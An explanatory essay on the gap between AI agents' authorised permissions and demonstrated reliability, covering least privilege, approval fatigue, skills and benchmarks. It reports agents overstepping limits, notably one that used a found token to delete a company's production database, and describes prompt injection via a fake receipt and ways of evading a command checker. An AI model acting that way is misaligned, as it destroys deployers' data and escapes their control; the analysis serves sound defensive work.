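# The gap between what deployed AI agents are authorised to do and what they have been shown to do

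## What an agent may do and what it has been shown to do

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and turns some of that text into action. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on access controls for agents, describes how the model generates a structured request to run a named function with certain parameters, and the function then transfers money, queries a database or sends an email.

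An agent's deployer is whoever puts it to work and gives it permissions, usually a company or public body but sometimes a single person. A counterparty is anyone outside the deployer's organisation who deals with the agent or is affected by what it does, such as the bank that executes its payments or the supplier waiting to be paid.

Anyone with the right login can widen an agent's permissions in minutes by changing its settings. Finding out how well the agent works takes longer, because it requires tests and records of use, which always concern particular tasks under particular conditions. Nothing forces the permissions to match this evidence, so an agent can be permitted to do many things that nobody has good evidence it does reliably. The scope gap is the part of its permissions that lacks such evidence.

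Suppose a company wants an agent to handle supplier invoices. It tests the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the payment system in which no real money moves. The agent processes 120 invoices, all under $2,000, with a clerk approving each payment, and all 120 pass. The company then connects the agent to the live system, lets it pay invoices of up to $50,000 without supervision, and also lets it change the suppliers' bank details on file. None of this is obviously reckless, since the test result was perfect and an accounts department has to do both jobs.

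### What a permission contains

"The agent can make payments" sounds like a complete permission and leaves most of it out. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, defines authority as the permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact across systems and data. Where the deployer grants it explicitly, authority also includes the power to make commitments that bind the organisation. A usable description of a permission covers at least the following:

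- **Tools.** The functions the agent can call. The invoice agent has one for payments and one for editing supplier records.
- **Resources.** The accounts, files and records that those tools reach. A payment tool connected to one bank account is a much smaller permission than the same tool connected to all of them.
- **Limits on money or volume.** Spending caps and rate limits. A cap of $50,000 per invoice leaves open how many such invoices the agent can pay in a day.
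- **Duration.** A permission can end with the task for which the deployer granted it, or it can be a standing permission, which stays in force afterwards.
- **Reversibility.** Whether anyone can undo the action, and at what cost. This belongs to the action more than to the permission, but a deployer can restrict an agent to actions that someone can undo.
- **Supervision.** Whether a person approves each action beforehand, reviews a sample afterwards, or does neither.

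An agent also needs both access and authorisation before it can do anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the AI safety group Apollo Research, distinguish a system's "affordances", the opportunities open to it, from its permissions. Their example is a social media site, where an AI system may have the technical access to read posts but no permission to publish any, or permission to publish but no way of reaching the site.

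A permission can allow an action without limiting how fast an agent performs it. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, discusses the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its operating system. According to reports it cites, the agent's activity led platforms such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts in December 2025. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale goods. The agent had permission to simulate taps on the screen, and it tapped faster than any human could (every 50 milliseconds in the survey's reconstruction), which triggered the platforms' defences against bots. The operating system checked whether the agent had permission to tap, but that permission set no limit on speed.

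### Four kinds of scope

Evidence that an agent can pay invoices is always evidence that it paid particular invoices under particular conditions, such as for certain amounts and suppliers, in a sandbox or for real, and with or without a clerk watching. It therefore makes sense to treat a task and the conditions in which the agent does it as a pair. Four sets of these pairs matter here. Their names are working terms because no standard vocabulary exists. *Before the Tool Call*, for instance, also uses the term "authorization gap", but for the difference between what agents can do and what they should do.

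- The **authorised scope**, A, is every pair that the agent's permissions allow, with all the resources, limits, duration and supervision that the permissions specify.
- The **exercised scope**, E, is the part of A that the agent has used.
- The agent's **capability**, K, is every pair in which it could do the task, whether or not anyone has tested it.
- The **demonstrated scope**, D, is every pair for which evidence shows that the agent meets a stated level of reliability.

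The scope gap is then the authorised set minus the demonstrated set:

G = A \ D

that is, everything the agent may do for which nobody has shown that it does it reliably enough.

The demonstrated scope, D, depends on the stated level of reliability. A company that tolerates one wrong payment in fifty has a larger D than a company that tolerates only one in ten thousand, even if both run the same agent and hold the same test results. Nobody can check a deployer's claim to have no gap unless the deployer states that level.

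E can also grow without D growing, for example if the invoice agent pays 3,000 invoices and nobody checks whether the right amounts reached the right suppliers. Sometimes D extends beyond A, because a deployer has good evidence that the agent can do a task but still forbids it. (Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "deployment overhang" for a related case, in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.) Nobody observes K directly, and tests and records are samples from it.

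People in the field more often talk about levels than sets, as in a "high-autonomy" agent. A level is easier to state, but it hides the variation that matters. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of organisations that use AI in software development, found that the authority of AI varied between stages of work within a single organisation. One respondent's organisation ran autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old systems, while people kept firm control of high-stakes decisions about architecture. In an automotive company, the AI had little authority over the architecture of the whole system, a moderate amount over building components, and a growing amount over reworking individual modules. A reader could learn almost nothing about what the AI may do from a single level that averaged these. Test evidence is just as uneven, and it need not be strongest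 where the AI has the most authority.

### The invoice agent's gap

Laid out as pairs, the company's decision looks like this:

| What the company permits | Nearest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices under $2,000, with a clerk approving each | 120 of 120 sandbox invoices of the same size, with a clerk | Some evidence |
| Paying invoices under $2,000, unsupervised | The same 120, with a clerk who is no longer there | Weak evidence |
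| Paying invoices from $2,000 to $50,000, unsupervised | Smaller invoices, with a clerk | Weak evidence |
| Changing suppliers' bank details | Nothing | No evidence |

The test closely matches only one case, small invoices with a clerk's approval, and the company has just changed those conditions. Even for that case, the test provides only some evidence, because it ran in a sandbox rather than on the live system. Whether 120 clean runs are enough also depends on how rare the company needs failures to be.

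Removing the clerk weakens the evidence from the 120 runs, and how much depends on what counted as a pass. If a run passed because the clerk approved it, the record reflects the clerk's attention as well as the agent's accuracy, and a clerk who has approved ninety correct payments in a row may not read the next one closely. If the clerk quietly corrected some account numbers and the company scored the final payment, the record is even weaker evidence. The runs would be much better evidence of how the agent performs unsupervised if someone had compared its own proposals with the right answers before the clerk saw them.

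Larger invoices call for many of the same steps as small ones, so results on small invoices are some evidence of how an agent will handle larger ones. An agent that reads a $1,900 invoice correctly will probably read a $2,100 one correctly. A $40,000 invoice is often a different kind of document. It may involve staged deliveries, retentions or a contract to check against, and a forger has more reason to take trouble over it. The test on small invoices does not show whether the agent can handle these differences.

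To change a supplier's bank details, the agent has to judge whether the request really comes from the supplier. The 120 payments to accounts already on file did not require that judgement. Mistakes made with this permission are also the hardest to undo, since one wrong change misdirects every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices. The agent can also combine its permissions, entering a new account and then paying $50,000 into it without involving a second person.

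### Least privilege and other neighbours of the gap

Excess privilege, meaning permissions beyond what the task needs, is the problem that people most readily confuse with the scope gap. The rule against it is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer stated the rule in 1974 in an account of Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. The best-known version came the next year from Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats, and the airline may well withhold the power to print out a list of passengers. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that if few programs hold a privilege, an investigator has few programs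 to audit after someone misuses it. (The paper's vocabulary can mislead a modern reader. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, and has nothing to do with ability.)

A deployer who applies least privilege compares an agent's permissions with its task and removes any the task doesn't need. This comparison doesn't consider how well the agent does the task, so an agent can hold exactly the permissions it needs without any evidence that it can use them well. The invoice agent comes close to this. Suppliers do change banks and someone has to update the records, so a strict auditor of privileges could approve the permission to update them without seeing a single test. An agent can also hold a permission its task doesn't need and have no scope gap for it. This happens when a deployer moves an agent with a long, well-checked record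 of issuing refunds to other work without withdrawing the refund permission.

Least privilege still helps with the gap, because each permission that a deployer removes is one less to find evidence for. It also limits the loss when the evidence turns out to be misleading. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on agents that change over time, uses evidence to judge whether an agent will mishandle its authority, and a fixed ceiling to limit how much the agent could do if that evidence is wrong. A deployer needs both. An untested agent with a low ceiling can cause only small losses, at an unknown frequency, which may be acceptable. The invoice company has raised its agent's ceiling twenty-five-fold based on evidence gathered below the old ceiling.

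Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles bear on the company's decision. Under "fail-safe defaults", access starts at none and the designer has to justify each thing that should be accessible. This principle was written for access rules, not test records, but in both cases the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to grant access. "Separation of privilege" means a lock with two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open it. The clerk held a second key, and the company took it away at the same time as it expanded what the lock protects. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a company might have good reasons to depart from this one, though it would want those reasons to include some evidence.

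An agent that opens files it has no right to open, or gets round a spending cap, is acting outside A, which is a separate failure. The remedy is to enforce the permissions with a check between the model's request and the function it names. This follows the principle, stated in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), that possession of a tool does not imply permission to use it. *Before the Tool Call* argues that agents lack a standard mechanism of this kind. Even a perfect one would let through everything the deployer had authorised. If the invoice agent sends $48,000 to the wrong supplier on file, the payment goes out because the tool, the amount and the account are all within its permissions.

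A gap also doesn't mean that the agent lacks ability. The invoice agent may be excellent at changing bank details, but nobody has tested it. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources, and propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment. A deployer usually wants to know about an agent's propensities but may only have evidence about its capabilities. G does include some pairs in which the agent is incompetent, among them any it has failed in a test. A deployer who permits work the agent has failed is taking a known risk, but one who permits untested work doesn't know how large the risk is.

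### Fixed permissions and changing trustworthiness

Shi and colleagues treat the mismatch as a security problem. They observe that conventional software checks a user or program once, at login, and gives it a fixed set of privileges from then on. This works tolerably when a program follows the same code every time, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read. An agent with permission to read a mailbox might summarise meeting notes, or it might extract password-reset links after reading a malicious instruction in one of the messages. Its permissions are the same in both cases. They call this combination of fixed permissions and changing trustworthiness the "Trust-Authorization Mismatch".

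Their proposed remedy is to decide action by action. A system would score its trust in the agent's current beliefs, B, and intended plan, I, score the risk, R, of the permission, P, that the action needs, and compare the ratio with a threshold:

T(B, I) / R(P) ≥ θ

Trust is a product of scores, so a single low score lowers the result. Risk is the highest of three scores, which rate how confidential the data is, how irreversible the action is and how far its effects reach. The agent acts alone above a high threshold, a person has to confirm the action in a middle band, and the system blocks the action below that.

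The idea is reasonable and the numbers are only illustrations. For the Doubao phone, the survey gives the agent's plan a trust score of 0.2 because the agent taps at inhuman speed, and sets the risk at 0.9, which produces a ratio of 0.2 against a threshold of 1.2. The survey caps the trust score for beliefs at 1. If the same cap applies to plans, even a flawless plan with a risk of 0.9 could reach a ratio of only about 1.1, which is still below the threshold. The survey also gives the number of papers it covers as more than 200 in one place, 87 in another and 81 in a third.

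Shi and colleagues also argue that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent and every input, whether the agent will ever violate its permissions. They derive this from the classic proof that no program can predict, for all programs, whether they will finish (the halting problem). They conclude that risk cannot be quantified beforehand, which overstates what the proof shows. We can estimate how often a particular spreadsheet program crashes without solving the halting problem, and we can estimate one agent's failure rate on one kind of invoice in the same way. The proof only rules out certainty about all inputs, including those that an attacker designs.

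In the survey, "trust" means confidence in the agent's state when it acts: where its information came from, how sure the model is, and whether the plan fits the request. Benchmark results can feed into some of the scores. For example, the survey proposes rating a tool by how consistently different models call it in MCP-Bench, a public test of agents' tool use. But none of the scores measures how often the deployer's own agent has done the task in hand correctly. Suppose an agent has never processed a $40,000 invoice in any test, and a genuine one arrives through the usual channel from a supplier of ten years' standing. The trust scores would still be about as high as they can be, because the information is sound and the plan is exactly what the company asked for.

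## How agents come to hold broad permissions

The invoice company chose to widen its agent's permissions. An agent can also end up with broad permissions that nobody chose for it, for instance because it uses a person's existing login or because the narrowest permission available was still broad. In each case, someone could at some point ask for evidence that the agent does the newly permitted things reliably, but usually nothing requires them to.

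### Inheriting a person's access

The easiest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it use an employee's access. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can run on a programmer's own computer, where its commands can reach whatever the programmer's can unless somebody confines it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes how many companies set up an agent as they would an employee's computer, with a fixed set of credentials that covers everything the role might ever need.

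Whoever set the breadth of that access was therefore thinking of a human employee, possibly years ago. Roles are broad because, as Noyan points out, companies could not feasibly set a person's access task by task. An accounts clerk gets access to every supplier's file although she needs only a few on any given day, and the company relies on her training, her judgement and her wish to keep her job to prevent misuse. None of the evidence for trusting her concerns the agent. When the agent first logs in under the clerk's role, the company could check which of the role's tasks anyone has tested it on, but the login system checks only the credentials.

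Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a shared body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent could delete the server's branches because it had access to the server. Anthropic doesn't say how much work the deletion removed or whether anyone restored it, so the case is better evidence of how such accidents happen than of how serious they are.

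Telling an agent to be careful does not narrow its access. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Coarse permission categories

Deployers cannot grant an agent narrower permissions than the platform offers. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, encountered this limit in April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page) while using an agent in the code editor Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes founder Jer Crane's account at length.

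By that account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It looked for another credential and found an API token, which software uses like a password, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held both the company's production database, which contained live customer data, and the backups. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He says that Railway gave no warning that the token also allowed every other operation in its API, including deleting volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known.

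Railway gives the same account of the mechanics. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent a request to the API, which ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any automated script. Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware also reported, extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

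The software allowed the agent to do far more than anyone had chosen to permit. Crane had never decided to let the agent delete the database, and nobody had asked it to. But the agent could read the token, and Railway's system treated the token as full authority. Crane also published the agent's later explanation, which quotes an instruction against running destructive commands unless the user asks. A model's account of its own behaviour may not describe what caused it. But if the agent did have that instruction, it did not limit what the token could do.

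In a case like this, the platform determines how broad the permission is by choosing which operations to bundle together. Evidence could inform that permission if the platform asked customers creating a token which operations it was for and withheld the rest. Without that step, evidence about one operation is used to justify access to all of them. PocketOS's agent might have had a perfect record of changing domains, and the company would still have known nothing about how it handled volumes. The invoice company could have the same problem if its accounting system offered a single permission to "edit supplier records". An agent tested on correcting phone numbers would then also be able to change bank details.

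Yan roughly measured how badly broad permission categories fit what tools can do. Three people labelled 120 tools by the kinds of action each could perform, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending. Yan then assigned each tool a broad scope of the sort many online services use (read, write or admin) and listed the actions that scope implied. The list matched the human labels exactly for only 16.7% of tools. A language model given each tool's description matched them for 72.5%, although this includes 20 tools that Yan had used to refine the model's instructions. The tools were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so neither figure applies to tools in general, but the gap suggests that platforms could offer much better categories than read, write and admin.

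### Approval prompts that become routine

By default, Claude Code has asked the user before running a command or modifying a file. In principle, deciding one action at a time lets the user base permissions on more evidence than any other arrangement would, because the user sees each action beforehand and can learn over time what the agent gets right. In practice, users approve most prompts. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode gave the approval rate as 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

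The approval rate would also be high if nearly every command were harmless and users read each one carefully. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that users are still clicking reflexively, citing the 39% of Claude's plans that they reject. If these two rates were the only evidence, I would not put much weight on comparing them, since people reject plans over matters of taste and it's easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a line of code.

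 Anthropic's experiment is better evidence.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a prepared environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic was also making the case for a feature that replaces the prompts, and the people who got through fifty prompts may have been quick to approve prompts from the start. Even so, about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it, before fatigue had much time to set in.

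Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but does not say clearly whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent because a Python program can run any other command. 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

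Anthropic says many users set up these blanket rules for convenience. For example, a programmer might watch the agent run harmless test scripts thirty times, get tired of confirming them, and let it run any Python script without asking. The thirty runs are decent evidence that the test scripts are safe, but the rule also covers a script that empties a directory or uploads a file of passwords.

The log of past approvals doesn't fill this hole, for the same reason that the clerk's approvals were weak evidence about the invoice agent.

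### Permissions that outlast their use

A "don't ask again" rule is a standing permission, and so was the PocketOS token. Somebody grants such a permission for a reason that holds on the day, and it stays in force because nobody has a reason to revisit it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure what accumulates. They look at a workflow one step at a time, compare the permissions that the agent could use with those that the step needs, and count the surplus. If Rₜ is the set of permissions within the agent's reach at step t, and Nₜ is the set that step t needs, the total exposure over T steps is:

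exposure = |R₁ \ N₁| + |R₂ \ N₂| + … + |R_T \ N_T|

Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a configuration and send a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, so its exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the exposure is zero, and the agent can still do the whole job.

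Yu and colleagues use the term privilege creep for one part of the surplus, the persistence of permissions that the workflow needed earlier and will not need again. Permissions that the agent receives too early or never needs also add to the total exposure, but they are not creep and need a different remedy.

They then wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations, and replayed each under four regimes. Full Access gives the agent every permission in the domain. Static Task Scope gives it exactly what the task needs, from the start to the end. Monotonic On-Demand adds each permission when a step first needs it and never takes one away, and Step Lease makes each permission expire with its step. The averages over the 12 workflows were:

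| Regime | Total exposure | Part left over from earlier steps | Permissions still usable after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting an agent's permissions from full access to exactly what the task needs removes most of the exposure, but it does nothing to stop permissions from accumulating over time. A deployer can therefore apply least privilege well when setting up a task and still leave the agent with permissions it no longer needs.

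These numbers follow mostly from how the workflows are designed. Every step needs one new permission, so an agent that never gives any back carries n(n − 1)/2 leftover permissions, summed over n steps: 6 for four steps, 10 for five, 15 for six and 21 for seven. An even mix of those lengths averages 13. Step Lease scores zero because Yu and colleagues tell it in advance what each step needs, and they call it an upper bound rather than something a company could deploy. The replay shows how to count privilege creep but does not measure how much of it real companies have.

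In a separate trial, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, had to read a message in a simulated mailbox, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the approved reply and asked for a second email to an outside address. The model tried to send this email in all 12 of those runs. It succeeded in all nine runs under the regimes that let permissions persist, and in none of the three under Step Lease. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs, so expiring permissions did not prevent it from doing the task.

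The repeated runs produced identical sequences of actions, so the result is closer to a single example than to a success rate. Current models also resist planted instructions much better. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, such attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. But permission expiry works regardless of how well the model resists attacks, and it would also stop an ordinary mistake that needed the old permission.

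Renewing an expired permission also gives people a reason to ask how the agent has been doing and whether the work or the model has changed since the last time. With a standing permission, they may never have a reason to ask. These measurements don't capture that advantage of expiry.

### Installed skills

A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular kind of work. An agent loads it when a request seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen other agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a user approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. Its scripts may run with all the user's privileges on the machine, although some products confine them to a sandbox.

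Li and colleagues attribute much of the problem to skills having no binding list of what they need. Without one, the user who approves a skill can't compare its needs with its access, and nobody can tell whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough. ChatGPT's plugins, an earlier way of extending a language model, had to list the operations they offered and could perform only those.

Updates further weaken the single approval. If the software doesn't ask again when a skill's files change, approval of the first version also covers instructions in later versions that the user has never seen. Even a user who tested the original carefully would have tested different instructions from the ones the agent now follows. An update would be a natural time to repeat the test, or at least to show the user what had changed.

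Attackers have already exploited the user's trust. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace to steal credentials. Registries can screen for malicious skills, but even one that isn't malicious can lead an agent to do something its deployer would not allow.

In September, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) measured how often skills that pass a registry's checks instruct an agent to do something that many operators forbid an agent to do unattended. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes software for checking agents' actions, and they used that software to classify 66,192 skill versions from ClawHub, the main public registry for the agent OpenClaw. ClawHub runs three scanners on each version before publishing it, and a language model then gives a verdict based on the results. The three scanners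 and the model all rated 29,257 of the versions clean. Of these, 705 (2.4%) contained such an instruction.

In 658 of the 705, the instruction was to fetch code from the internet and run it. The most common example is a one-line command that downloads a vendor's installation script and executes it immediately. Programmers do this routinely, and the scanners were right to find nothing malicious in it. To establish what operators forbid, Taneja and Weber rely on two security standards rather than a survey of operators. The standards, from the Center for Internet Security and the US standards agency NIST, restrict unauthorised scripts and software of unknown origin. Taneja and Weber say it is not settled how an auditor would apply them to an agent.

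The figure of 705 should also be discounted somewhat, because a single publisher, oomol, accounts for 506 of the skills by repeating the same installation line across its catalogue. Without oomol, 199 skills from 134 publishers remain. Taneja and Weber checked a random sample of 100 by hand and judged 92 of the detections correct, with no sign of malicious intent in any of them. One person did the checking by reading the documentation, which would probably not expose a competent attacker.

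In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions of 39 skills in a sandbox and executed 144 commands, only 2 of which appeared word for word in the skills' documents. Differences in wording matter little by themselves, since an agent that adds a version check to an installation command is still installing the same thing. More significantly, 50 of the commands (34.7%) belonged to a class of action that appeared nowhere in the skill's documented code. All 50 were generic shell commands, the catch-all class for commands that fit no other, and none belonged to a more severe class than the documents already contained. Someone who reviewed the documents would have failed to anticipate about a third of the commands, but in this sample would not have missed a more dangerous kind of action.

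In a further test, with skills whose documents did contain a forbidden kind of action, the agent attempted such an action in 23 of 53 cases, and Pheo's software stopped all 23. If the same rate applied to the 705 skills, about 281 would lead a similar agent to attempt something forbidden, after allowing for false detections (705 × 0.92 × 0.434). The software is easier to evade than the perfect score suggests. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms, it recognised an average of 52% across eight techniques, and none of the commands that split the job into downloading a file and then running it.

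A skill's author decides what it will tell the agent to do, the registry checks it for malicious content, and the user approves it once. The user could see evidence before approving, such as results from a trial run in a sandbox, but can currently install a skill without learning whether the agent reliably follows the skill's instructions.

### Whether narrower grants were available

Some of these broad permissions were clearly avoidable. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on its dashboard and only needed to extend it to the API. It is less clear whether deployers could routinely give agents only the permissions each task needs, because a person or a system has to work out what those are.

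Noyan tested whether software can predict which permissions a task needs from its description. He used 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the permissions the task required, out of a list of fifteen. He trained a small language model on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. He scored each method by how many permissions it removed compared with an agent that always holds all fifteen, giving the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest. Limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%.

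The 84.4% reduction looks large partly because it is measured against an agent with all fifteen permissions, but the model also removed 78.3% of the permissions that role limits alone had left in place. However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes these mistaken removals, so it overstates the useful reduction. Noyan had decided beforehand to call the system deployable only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and precision was at least 0.90. No setting he tried met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model working from six examples, removed a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but gave 42% of them an unnecessary one.

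Some excess permissions result from coarse categories. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess, because one label covers both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan concludes that finer categories would now help more than a better model. Crude rules about combinations of permissions can also block legitimate work. One rule barred any agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests. When Noyan applied it to each department's full set of permissions, without the model's narrowing, it blocked 28 of the 90 legitimate tasks in the data and analytics department, and none of the 28 needed to read an uploaded file.

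The alternative is to ask the user. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions a model passed on to them, which included all 7 excessive ones. The third first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

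The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, against 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the model's help. Only the difference from the group that decided everything remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers did worse mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved the actions when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

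Not every approval was a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 participants in the rule-writing group who saw that prompt approved it, presumably because they liked the idea. The study put no real money or messages at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The result is still evidence against the hope that people will draw narrow boundaries if given categories they understand. A few participants did choose "never", and their rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions that they covered.

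### The case for breadth

Deployers can reasonably defend broad permissions on the grounds that they can't predict what an agent will need and that each wrong guess interrupts useful work. Noyan's results support this. If a company used his system for an agent that handles fifty tasks a day, and the tasks resembled his, about eleven or twelve of them would stall or need a person to step in. Staff who had to deal with this every day would soon ask for the restrictions to be removed.

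Even without errors, asking for approval limits an agent's usefulness. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent prompts prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away, which is much of the reason for having an agent. Confining the agent to a sandbox avoids the prompts, but someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters who use auto mode, which asks much less often, submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Some of that difference may arise because heavier users are more likely to turn the feature on.

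Broad permissions also carry less risk where mistakes are easy to undo. Auto mode lets Claude edit files within a project without review because programmers can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. A deployer who can reverse any edit in a minute has little reason to wait for evidence of how often the agent makes bad ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to the PocketOS token or to the invoice agent's permission to change bank details.

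Anthropic's auto mode is meant to keep the convenience of broad permissions without the risk. The agent retains most of its permissions, and a second model checks risky actions just before they happen. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers, whereas people had blocked 13.6%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

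This is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise click through every prompt or switch the prompts off. But the check tests whether an action looks dangerous and whether the user wanted it. It doesn't measure how often the agent gets that kind of task right, and neither do the trust scores that Shi and colleagues propose.

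## What tests before deployment establish

The most direct way to learn how often an agent gets a task right is to give it the task many times before deployment and score the results. The invoice company did this with its 120 sandbox invoices. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare agents.

A score describes work that the agent has already done, and a permission covers work it has yet to do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about future work needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence about the exact configuration that the deployer will use. To get from its perfect score to the wider permission, the invoice company has to assume all of the following:

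1. The invoices in the test resemble the ones the agent will receive.
2. The live agent is the same system as the one in the test and works under the same conditions.
3. The agent really did the job in every run that passed.
4. Having succeeded once on a kind of invoice, the agent will succeed on it again.
5. Its success rate is high enough for what the permission allows.

Developers often draw a broad conclusion from a narrow test in a sentence or two. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells users that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in the model's judgement. The supporting test measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in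 similar situations. It is much weaker evidence that users can safely delegate bookkeeping to Astra, because an agent can stay within its authorised target and still pay the wrong supplier.

### Choosing the tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs one of the best-known tests of agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the nonprofit enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that a program can check.

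METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and results that no algorithm can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original research, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic checks. The tasks also need little background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. That may be very different from what someone who knows the project could do in the same time.

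METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. But when models had to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

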